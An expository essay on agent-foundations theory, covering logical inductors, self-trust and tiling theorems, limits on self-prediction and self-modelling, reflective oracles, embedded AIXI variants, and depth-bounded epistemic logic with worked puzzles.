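Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that sets the prices. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a fixed list of all efficient traders.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a cautious version whose orders shrink whenever they could push its total losses above b dollars.
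3. It merges all these versions into one large trader, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to an operation that adds to each price the number of shares the merged trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Because trading rules are continuous, this operation leaves some list of prices unchanged. For instance, if a trader orders 0.6 − p shares at a price of p, the unchanged price is 60 cents, where it orders nothing. At such prices the merged trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The program goes through lists of rational numbers until it finds one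 close enough to these prices.

The merged trader gains less than $1 in total over all days. After weighting, the cautious versions can lose at most $2 between them. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its cautious versions could too. Even multiplied by a tiny weight, that version's winnings would eventually exceed $3. The other versions would lose at most $2, so the merged trader would gain more than $1, which is impossible.

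The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits are coherent, with a price of $1 for every theorem and a price strictly between $0 and $1 for any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. So a program that does only a finite amount of work each day can approach a coherent set of beliefs that it never reaches. The guarantee does not apply to any particular day, so setting every price to zero on day 23 would still leave the market a logical inductor.

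### Trusting tomorrow's prices

A logical inductor can assign prices to sentences about its own prices, because a program computes those prices and the inductor's language can describe programs. It learns to predict its current prices accurately, except when a price is very close to the threshold it is being compared with. For the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will land on.

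Beliefs about future prices are more important for planning. A logical inductor expects the price of a sentence to stay the same on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that trust requires more than this. Suppose an agent gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that by tomorrow it will have found out whether φ is true, but will then believe φ if it is false and reject it if it is true. Its expected probability for φ tomorrow is still 0.5, even though it doesn't trust tomorrow's beliefs at all.

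The theorem on self-trust rules this out in the long run. It involves these quantities:

- φₙ is a series of sentences, pₙ a series of rational probabilities and δₙ a series of positive rational numbers. A program can write out the nth member of each in time polynomial in n.
- f(n) is a day later than n, and one can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).
- Wₙ is a weight that depends on the price of φₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ. In between, it rises in a straight line.
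- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n.

The theorem says that

lim inf (Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Wₙ) − pₙ × Eₙ(Wₙ)) ≥ 0 as n → ∞.

If the first term is smaller than the second, the shortfall must shrink towards zero as n grows. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later consider φₙ more than 95% likely, it already considers φₙ at least 95% likely under that supposition. The insane agent fails this test. With pₙ = 0.9, it assigns probability 0.5 to Wₙ being 1, but expects this only when φ is false, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.45.

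The weight must be gradual because of the liar paradox. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the agent should give it a probability of 0. With a sharp threshold at 0.5, the theorem would instead require a probability of at least 0.5. A gradual weight is small for prices just above the threshold, so the agent can trust its future beliefs in general and still disagree with them about paradoxical sentences.

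This property is the closest a logical inductor comes to the missing step □Safe(a) → Safe(a). It does not contradict Löb's theorem, because it concerns high probability instead of proof and holds only approximately, with errors that shrink toward zero over time. For the same reasons, it is weaker than the guarantee Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent needed about a particular child when it made its decision.

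### What a logical inductor costs

Nobody could run the program for long. If the traders mention 100 sentences on some day, the program has to check all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false for those sentences to test one list of prices. If it tries prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists to test. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also makes no decisions, not even about which questions are worth thinking about.

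Slow convergence is a deeper problem that faster hardware would not solve. No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. Suppose one could. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is then a program R that reads its own source code, estimates the limiting price of "R outputs 1" to within a third of a dollar, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 50 cents and 1 otherwise. PA can prove what R outputs by checking the computation, so the limiting price is $1 if R outputs 1 and $0 if R outputs 0. In the first case the estimate is above 50 cents, so R should have output 0. In the second it is below 50 cents, so R should have output 1.

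An agent that consults a logical inductor on a particular day therefore has no general way to tell whether a sentence's price is already near its limit. Bounds may exist for special classes of sentences, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are poor.

### When an agent keeps its own design

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply directly to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. In that paper, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

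The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse once it sees heads, so beforehand it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing to modify itself.

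The simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. In a fair world, where outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on how it decides, any policy that includes self-modification can be replaced by an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore has no reason to modify itself. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it makes every decision at the start, whereas real agents still have to think when they reach a new situation.

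In an earlier version of the theory, the agent chooses each response separately, and it can do badly because its choices are poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it has less than a one-in-three chance of pressing green on the other occasion, it expects to earn more by pressing red. Demski and colleagues first assume that such cases don't arise, but they find the result unsatisfying because the agent then trusts itself only on the assumption that its decisions are good.

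In the main theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. The theorem assumes that each self-modification determines the agent's response in exactly one other situation and cannot force further modifications. Suppose the agent considers an action m that would make it do x in some other situation.

1. By a fairness assumption, m is worth the same as going through the same outward motions without any modification, given that the agent will do x anyway.
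2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action that modifies nothing and a response in the other situation.
3. Suppose the agent knows only that its other response will be the one from the best combination, and not which response that is. The theorem assumes that the agent then expects to do at least as well as the best combination.
4. The agent is certain that the response that is best when considered separately is also the one from the best combination. This assumption excludes the coordination trap.
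5. The agent is certain that it will choose the response that is best when considered separately. It can therefore expect to do as well as in line 3 without modifying anything.

So m has no advantage over the best action that leaves the agent as it is. The argument partly satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent doesn't have to predict its other response.

The proof depends mostly on line 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. An agent with limited time to think would not usually know this. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which would need something like Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle to avoid paradox.

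Replacing the ideal probabilities with those of a logical inductor creates two problems. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for its own possible states of belief, but a sentence that lists all the probabilities the inductor assigns on a given day is far longer than any sentence to which it assigns a probability that day. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve these problems, but they have not yet proved a theorem for such an agent.

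A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in line 3 by letting the agent expect to fall slightly short of the best combination. If the expected shortfall is at most ε, so is the agent's preference for modifying itself. The paper then gives conditions under which this preference, averaged over all rounds, approaches zero for an agent that learns from repeated rounds. One version assumes that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another. Other versions replace this assumption with a different condition on the agent's options or require the agent to explore.

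An agent's average error can approach zero even if it makes infinitely many large errors. If the agent strongly preferred to modify itself on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would do so in only 1,000 of the first million rounds, and the average would still approach zero. But the agent could change itself permanently in just one of those rounds. Learning may not help with such changes because, as Demski and colleagues note, an agent never observes all the consequences of a modification that affects it forever.

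## Whether an agent can model and predict itself

Demski and colleagues' agent relies on its other response without knowing what that response will be. An agent could instead try to work out its own state and next act in detail. A counting argument shows that there is a limit to how much of itself it can record, and a relative of the liar paradox limits what it can predict. Agents can avoid the paradox by making probabilistic predictions about themselves, but the general constructions for doing this need more computation than any real agent has.

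### Counting states

Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 6 of them to record its own state. The memory has 1,024 possible states but the record has only 64 possible values, so on average 16 states share each value, and the record doesn't show which of them the machine is in. A different encoding doesn't help, because every 6-bit code has only 64 values. Even a 9-bit record would have only one value for every two states.

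The argument assumes that all 1,024 states can occur. If the machine instead always keeps a copy of its other 4 bits in the 6-bit record, the record determines the whole state. But the machine then has only 64 possible states, because keeping the copy rules out the other 960. In an extreme case, a program outputs a prediction that every bit of its memory will be 0 in one minute, and then clears its memory. It can predict its entire future state because it makes every other state impossible.

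A short description can also specify a large state if the state is regular. No scheme can shorten every state, however, because there are fewer short descriptions than states. In *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world might know the world's exact laws and starting conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

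A self-printing program recovers only its own text, so it doesn't escape the limit or prove that an agent can contain a complete model of itself, as people have claimed. The text is fixed, so a record of it doesn't have to distinguish between different possibilities, but a record of the running state does, because that state varies. For example, two copies of a chess program in the middle of different games have the same text but different memories, so the text can't be used to tell which game either copy is playing.

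Such a program can still learn a lot about its own state. It can look up any part of its memory without keeping a second copy. It can save all its memory to an external disk, which gives it an exact record of a past state. If it receives no input, it can also reconstruct an earlier state by rerunning its own code from the start, provided it has room for the calculation.

### Doing the opposite of what one predicts

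An agent must press either a left or a right button. It predicts which one it will press, then presses the other. Its prediction is always wrong, however much memory and time it has, and even if its behaviour is deterministic.

The contradiction arises only if the agent finishes the prediction before it acts, has access to it, and always does the opposite. An outside observer can still predict the agent's act perfectly by working out what the agent will predict and reversing it, but the agent cannot correctly predict its own act in time to use the prediction.

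This is the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, with the decider and the program that contradicts it combined in one agent. The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory, but the button argument works even for an agent with a few states. A similar argument applies to time limits. Suppose a predictor could always determine within half a second what any program will answer within one second. A program could run the predictor on itself and give the opposite answer in little more than half a second, making the prediction wrong. So no method can predict every program much faster than running it, although many programs can be predicted quickly, such as one that counts to a billion and then prints 7.

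Karl Popper used self-prediction to argue against Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present. Takács writes that Popper introduced the argument in 1950 and derived it from Gödel's work. According to the London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*, Popper meant it to hold even in an entirely Newtonian world. He claimed only that science does not imply determinism, not that determinism is false. The reviewer rejects Laplace's idea for a different reason, that nothing smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information. If the predictor is part of the world, Laplace's idea requires some subsystem of the universe to be able to predict all the universe's future events. Rummens and Cuypers call this property "embedded predictability", and a universe can be deterministic without having it.

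In the 1960s, Donald MacKay considered a person whose brain is fully deterministic. Suppose you are that person, and a scientist shows you an exact description of your brain as it will be in ten minutes. Believing it would change your brain. If the scientist has not allowed for this change, believing the description makes it false. If the scientist has, the description is accurate only if you believe it, so you would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that you are not unconditionally bound to accept any such description, even if onlookers can predict you without error.

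A prediction may still be able to take account of its own effects. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) objects to an earlier argument that it cannot. He argues that adaptive control theory, which engineers use for systems that adjust to their own behaviour, already handles such effects.

### An agent with no wish to defy its prediction

Suppose an agent must press left or right, and let g(p) be what it does after predicting p. The prediction is correct if g(p) = p. The defiant agent does the opposite of whatever it predicts, so no prediction it makes is correct. An agent that presses left whatever it predicts can predict itself correctly, but only by predicting left. If an agent does whatever it has predicted, both predictions are correct, so it needs some other reason to choose between them. For this agent, making the prediction amounts to making the decision.

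A correct self-prediction is possible more often when the agent predicts a quantity. Suppose a shopper spends less when she predicts a higher total, so that predicting p dollars leads her to spend 90 − p/2 dollars. If she predicts $40, she spends $70, but if she predicts $60, she spends exactly that. More generally, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prediction is correct if the prediction and the result both lie in the same closed interval and the result varies continuously with the prediction.

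If the defiant agent predicts its choice with a probability, it can give a value between certainty of left and certainty of right. Its prediction that it will press left with probability 1/2 is correct if it tosses a fair coin to choose a button whenever it makes that prediction.

A cooperative agent still has to find the correct prediction. If it can only do so by going through the reasoning that settles its choice, it will have made the choice by the time it can predict it. It can know what it will do shortly before it acts, but not early enough to skip the reasoning.

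### Observers inside the world they observe

Physicists have proved versions of these results that do not mention programs. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance is involved. It assumes that at least two states of the whole system include the same observer state. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by the fact that the observer has fewer independently variable parts than the whole system. The theorem allows the observer to measure some of its own properties accurately, and someone outside the system might distinguish the states that the observer cannot.

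In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument. An observer answers yes-or-no questions about its own properties, and counts as perfect for a property if its answer is right whatever state it is in. The observer must also be able to swap "yes" and "no". Aerts asks whether such an observer can observe its own perfection. If it correctly answers "no", Aerts argues, it has made a perfect observation, so the answer should have been "yes". This step seems to confuse the ability to observe a property correctly with the ability to judge whether one does so. For example, a driver can be right that they misread the fuel gauge and still misread it. Breuer's result does not depend on this step.

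Wolpert's version covers prediction, observation and memory together. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

- X(u) is the device's set-up in history u, including the question it has to answer.
- Y(u) is its conclusion, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Both conclusions occur in some history.

A device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some set-up guarantees that the device correctly answers "is Γ equal to γ?". No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would have to correctly answer "is your answer no?". That would require Y(u) = −Y(u), where Y(u) is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

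For every device there is also a question about the outside world that it cannot reliably answer. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, classical universe displays its prediction at noon. Let H be the set of states the universe can be in at one o'clock if the display reads "yes" at noon. Suppose the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If the display reads "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside H, so the computer is wrong either way, even if someone has put the correct answer into its program.

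Two devices cannot infer each other either, if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. If they could, the first could be set up to report the second's conclusion, so that Y₁ = Y₂, while the second was set up to report the opposite of the first's, so that Y₂ = −Y₁. No history satisfies both equations. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert describes such proofs as extensions of Epimenides' paradox, an ancient form of the liar paradox.

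The definition of inference is demanding, and the theorems are narrower than they seem. A device that fails on "is your answer no?" always gets "is your answer yes?" right, and anyone else can read its display. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity, some possible device infers it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, observe that such limits become much less strict when answers may be uncertain. For example, suppose a device scores 1 if it always answers correctly and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss. If two devices each have two equally likely set-ups, independent of the other's, Wolpert's formula for accuracy implies that their scores for inferring each other add up to at most 1. Both can score 1/2, which means being right three times out of four on average, but if one is perfect, the other can do no better than a coin toss.

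### Adding a monitor

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that a system cannot make its self-model complete by adding a component that monitors the rest. They assume that the system and its environment are finite, that the two are not entangled (so each has a definite state of its own), and that information passes between them only across a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, the system needs a reference frame, which is a physical standard of comparison such as a ruler.

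The proof compares the number of bits a reference frame reads with the number of parts it needs. In the simplest case, a frame that reads m bits needs about m² log₂ m binary parts, or 332 parts for 10 bits. With access to only 10 bits, it cannot inspect all its parts, so it cannot determine by observation how large it is or how it would respond to every input. A second frame cannot determine the first one's responses either, because it doesn't have access to all the bits that the first one reads. A monitor is another component with the same limitation, so the system can always receive inputs that it cannot predict, however many monitoring layers it has.

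This restricts what a system can find out by observing itself. The number 332 fits into 9 bits, and a designer could supply it with the rest of the blueprint. Fields and colleagues reply that a program's text would not be enough in general, because by Rice's theorem no method can determine from the text of an arbitrary program what function it computes. But a component may still be able to understand one particular simple program. Fields and colleagues accept that systems have and use self-models. Their conclusion that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" goes further than the proof, because a model can leave out almost everything about a system and still be right about what it includes.

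Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a simpler argument that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define awareness of a process as observing it and predicting it with a model. They assume that an agent has limited resources, that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them, that information takes time to travel, and that awareness can lag behind a process only by a limited time. A chain of monitoring processes must then end with a process that nothing monitors, unless some of them monitor one another in a loop. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat a loop as a single larger process, which they say cannot be aware of itself because it would have to be aware of its awareness, and so on without end. This step needs more support than they give it, because a self-printing program avoids the same kind of regress when it reproduces its own text. They leave open whether such loops can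 exist.

### Randomising at the critical point

MIRI compares the problem to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the construction crew will see the map and build the road to disprove it. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if each player can predict the other better than chance. In game theory's solution, both players choose each move with probability 1/3, since neither can then gain by changing strategy. But programs that try to reach this solution by running each other's code never finish.

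Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to solve this problem. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Ordinarily, an oracle that decides whether programs halt cannot decide this for programs that consult it. Those programs require a stronger oracle, which has the same limit, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself.

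Each question names a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may use random numbers and put questions to the oracle. If M is certain to output either 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is below p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of "yes".

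Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no", making 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers "yes" half the time. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the oracle answers "yes" 20% of the time and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

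A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once. A program can learn from the oracle the exact probability that it will take an action, but not whether it will take it. Each answer at the critical point is a new random draw, so the program can't learn the answer in advance and plan around it. The oracle does not solve the halting problem, because the rules allow either answer when a program never outputs anything.

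No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities, even to within 1/3. If one could, another program could use it to estimate the oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite. The same argument shows that no program can compute a logical inductor's limiting prices.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. For each question, a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's probability, but there is no general way to tell how close any estimate is. The problem is easier when finitely many programs with a time limit ask questions only about one another. The rules then become a finite set of polynomial conditions, which a computer can solve, although this quickly becomes impractical as the number of questions grows.

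### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans by considering every possible course of action. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions from its past behaviour. For each available action, it estimates how much reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. With two actions per step and ten steps to go, AIXI has to compare 1,024 sequences of actions even if it knows how the environment will respond, while Self-AIXI compares only the two actions available at the current step. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI.

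Self-AIXI avoids the button paradox because it predicts only its later actions, not its present one. But its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. For example, in Demski and colleagues' problem with the red and green buttons, an agent that expects to press red on the other occasion does better by pressing red now.

Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent inside it. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent predicts both its observations and its actions, and updates its beliefs on both. If it gives the true universe some positive probability from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, its predictions become accurate over time, even if the other agents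 are learning too.

It is hard to give an agent a set of hypotheses that includes a universe containing the agent itself. AIXI's usual hypotheses are all the computable environments, but AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains an agent like it. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to widen the set to universes containing agents that consult the oracle. The agent can then consider a universe it belongs to, and each agent can form consistent predictions about others that are predicting it.

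An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for FairBot, suppose the agent assigns probability r to the other player making the same choice as it does. It expects 2r points from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above 3/4, as it is against an exact copy, where r is 1. FairBot has to read its opponent's source code, whereas this agent can learn from experience how similar the other player is. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's, and defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues defend it as the rational way for an agent to reason about a world that it is part of.

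They prove that such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's behaviour is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what happens but can remain wrong about what would have happened had the agent taken actions it never takes.

The universal version favors simpler universes, halving a universe's weight for each extra bit in its description. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The agent therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it.

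Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, objects that the framework inherits a weakness from AIXI. The length of a description depends on a reference machine, in effect the programming language it is written in. Changing the language changes each length by at most the length of a translator, but a 100-bit translator can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. With unlimited data, the choice of language eventually stops affecting predictions, but a bounded agent may never see enough data for that to happen.

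Bennett proposes choosing the rule that remains compatible with the most possible futures, rather than the shortest rule. In simulated worlds with 32 to 64 states, where some unseen constraints were more likely than others, this principle fell short of the best choice by an average of 0.2 bits, compared with 7.3 bits for choosing the shortest rule. Each bit is a factor of two in the odds of generalising correctly. But Bennett designed the tests within the rival theory, and the number of compatible futures seems to depend on the chosen vocabulary too.

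Limited computing power is a more basic problem. MIRI points out that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and so know all the consequences of their beliefs. The essay defends studying agents that nobody could run as a way to understand problems that real agents also face, but it expresses doubt that a real agent's difficulties are just smaller versions of the ideal agent's. The oracle gives an ideal agent consistent answers to the endless series "I predict that you predict that I predict". A bounded agent has no oracle, and it has to stop at some point if it works through the series one step at a time.

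## How many levels of belief about belief an agent can use

With more agents, each may have to work through more chains like "I predict that you predict that I predict". "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol believes it is raining" follows the chain Ann, Bob, Carol. We can leave out chains in which an agent directly follows itself, because in the standard logic of knowledge an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. With three agents, any of them can come first and either of the other two can take each later place, which gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 chains of length five and more than 1.5 million of length twenty.

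Two agents have only two chains of each length, but the number of possible beliefs still grows very quickly. Suppose the only fact in question is whether it is raining, and a belief is the set of possibilities an agent leaves open. Ann then has three possible first-order beliefs: that it is raining, that it isn't, and that it could be either. Her second-order beliefs cover both the weather and Bob's first-order belief. These have 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, and she can leave open any non-empty set of them, which makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible second-order beliefs. By the same calculation, she has 2¹²⁶ − 1 possible third-order beliefs. Recording which one she holds takes 126 bits, and recording an arbitrary fourth-order belief would take more than 10³⁸ bits.

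### A logic with a depth limit

Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, give each agent a number, its depth, that limits how much nesting it can handle. The depth of a sentence is the largest number of "knows" nested inside one another. "It is raining" has depth 0, "Bob knows that it is raining" has depth 1, and "Carol knows that Bob knows that it is raining" has depth 2. An agent knows a sentence φ if two conditions hold:

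- The agent's depth is at least the depth of φ.
- φ is true in every possible world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

An agent of depth 0 can know facts about the weather but nothing about what anyone, including itself, knows. Knowing about its own knowledge also uses up a level, so an agent whose depth equals the depth of φ can know φ but cannot know that it knows φ. Depths can also vary between possible worlds, so an agent may be unsure of another agent's depth or of its own.

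The limit applies only to how deeply beliefs can be nested. Within that depth, an agent still knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the proof.

Following a public announcement uses up some of an agent's depth. An announcement of depth 1 lowers the depth of every agent that can follow it by 1. An agent too shallow to follow an announcement keeps its depth but can't tell whether anyone announced anything. So an agent of depth 1 follows the first of two depth-1 announcements but misses the second, and it misses a single depth-2 announcement entirely.

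Arthaud and Rinard also examined two simpler rules, and both give wrong results. If every announcement lowers every agent's depth, an agent that cannot follow an announcement ends up knowing nothing, not even trivial truths. If shallow agents ignore an announcement without becoming uncertain about it, they can end up knowing what deeper agents have learned from it.

### Three muddy children

Ann, Bob and Carol have been playing outside, and all three have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone wants to go and wash. Nobody moves the first two times, and at the third question all three go. Ann can reason as follows:

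1. Suppose Ann is clean. Then Bob sees mud only on Carol.
2. Bob can then consider the possibility that he is clean too. In that case Carol would see no mud, and she would have gone to wash at the first question.
3. Carol did not go, so Bob would have realised that he was muddy and gone at the second question.
4. Bob did not go either, so Ann is muddy.

The father's announcement supplies a third level of knowledge, which line 2 depends on, even though every child can already see two muddy faces. Before the announcement, Ann knows that Bob knows there is mud, because both can see Carol. But she doesn't know that Bob knows that Carol knows there is mud. As far as Ann can tell, she might be clean. If she were, Bob would have to allow that he might be clean too, in which case Carol would see no mud.

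In Arthaud and Rinard's version, Carol announces that she doesn't know whether she is muddy, and then Bob announces the same about himself. Each announcement has depth 1, so Ann needs a depth of at least 2 to follow both. In general, a child who solves the puzzle with k muddy children must have a depth of at least k − 1 and must know that she has it. If Ann has depth 2 but thinks it might be only 1, she can't be sure that she took in Bob's announcement, so she doesn't solve the puzzle. In 2013, Jude Kline had found the same depth for three children, using a logic that lists which chains of agents a reasoner can follow.

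Ann also has to know something about Bob's depth. If it might be 0, he might have missed Carol's announcement, and Ann could learn nothing from his failure to work out that he is muddy. Arthaud and Rinard prove that it is enough for Ann to know that her own depth is at least 2 and that Bob knows his is at least 1. Versions with more children need a longer chain of such knowledge. With a hundred muddy children, the first child needs depth 99, far more than people are thought to have.

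A child could also solve the puzzle by counting. A child who sees m muddy children is muddy too if nobody has gone to wash after m questions. A single proof by induction shows that this rule works for every m, just as a single proof shows that FairBot cooperates for every large k. Using the rule requires no nested beliefs, but it works only if the other children behave as though they follow it too.

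### Many levels are not the same as all levels

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even a hundred levels are not as good as infinitely many for practical purposes.

In a version with simple numbers, Ann and Bob each choose A or B. They are playing the A-game with 60% probability and the B-game otherwise. If both choose the letter of the actual game, each gets 1 point. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2 points. A player scores 0 in every other case.

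Only Ann learns which game it is. In the B-game, her computer automatically sends Bob a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, so the computers send about a hundred messages on average. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

When the first message arrives, Bob knows that it is the B-game. When his confirmation arrives, Ann knows that he knows, and each further message adds another level. But suppose both players reason perfectly and expect the other to do so:

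1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, it is the A-game. Choosing B can't gain her anything there and may cost her 2 points, so she chooses A.
2. If Bob has received nothing, it is almost certainly the A-game, in which Ann chooses A. So he chooses A too.
3. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message failed or Bob's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because Bob's computer sends a confirmation only if her message arrives. If her message failed, Bob chooses A, by line 2. Choosing B would therefore give her a slightly less than even chance of gaining 1 point and otherwise cost her 2. Choosing A costs nothing, so she chooses A.
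4. The same reasoning applies to Bob if his computer has sent one message, then to Ann if hers has sent two, and so on.

Both players therefore choose A however many messages get through, and in the B-game they earn nothing. If the B-game were common knowledge, they could both choose B and get a point each, and neither would have a reason to switch.

The argument against B takes about as many steps as there are messages. If Ann and Bob could each reason through only ten steps, they could not complete it after fifty messages. If both then chose B, they would do better than two perfect reasoners, so a depth limit is not always a handicap.

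### Infinite hierarchies in finite tables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes two main ways of modelling what players believe about one another. One uses possible worlds, as Arthaud and Rinard do. The other uses type spaces, which John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. A type is a label for everything a player believes. For each type, the model gives a probability for each combination of the other player's choice and type.

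Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an example with two types for each player. With "left" and "right" as the choices, it looks like this:

| Type | Beliefs about the other player |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | 100%: Bob chooses left and is Bob 1 |
| Ann 2 | 30%: Bob chooses left and is Bob 2; 70%: Bob chooses right and is Bob 2 |
| Bob 1 | 50%: Ann chooses left and is Ann 2; 50%: Ann chooses right and is Ann 1 |
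| Bob 2 | 100%: Ann chooses right and is Ann 2 |

If Ann is of type Ann 1, one can read off her beliefs order by order:

- First order: she is certain that Bob will choose left.
- Second order: she is certain that Bob thinks she is equally likely to choose left or right.
- Third order: she is certain that Bob gives a 50% chance to her being certain of left, and a 50% chance to her thinking he will choose right with probability 70%.

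The list never ends, because the rows refer to one another in a loop. Finding the beliefs of all four types at each further order takes one more pass through the four rows. A depth limit therefore restricts an agent that writes out each level separately, but not one that stores a loop and follows it as far as needed.

Even the common certainty that Rubinstein's players lack can be written as a table with two rows. In the first row, Ann is certain that they are playing the B-game and that Bob is the type in the second row. In the second, Bob is certain that they are playing the B-game and that Ann is the type in the first. The players could easily store this table, but their messages never give them strong enough evidence to adopt it.

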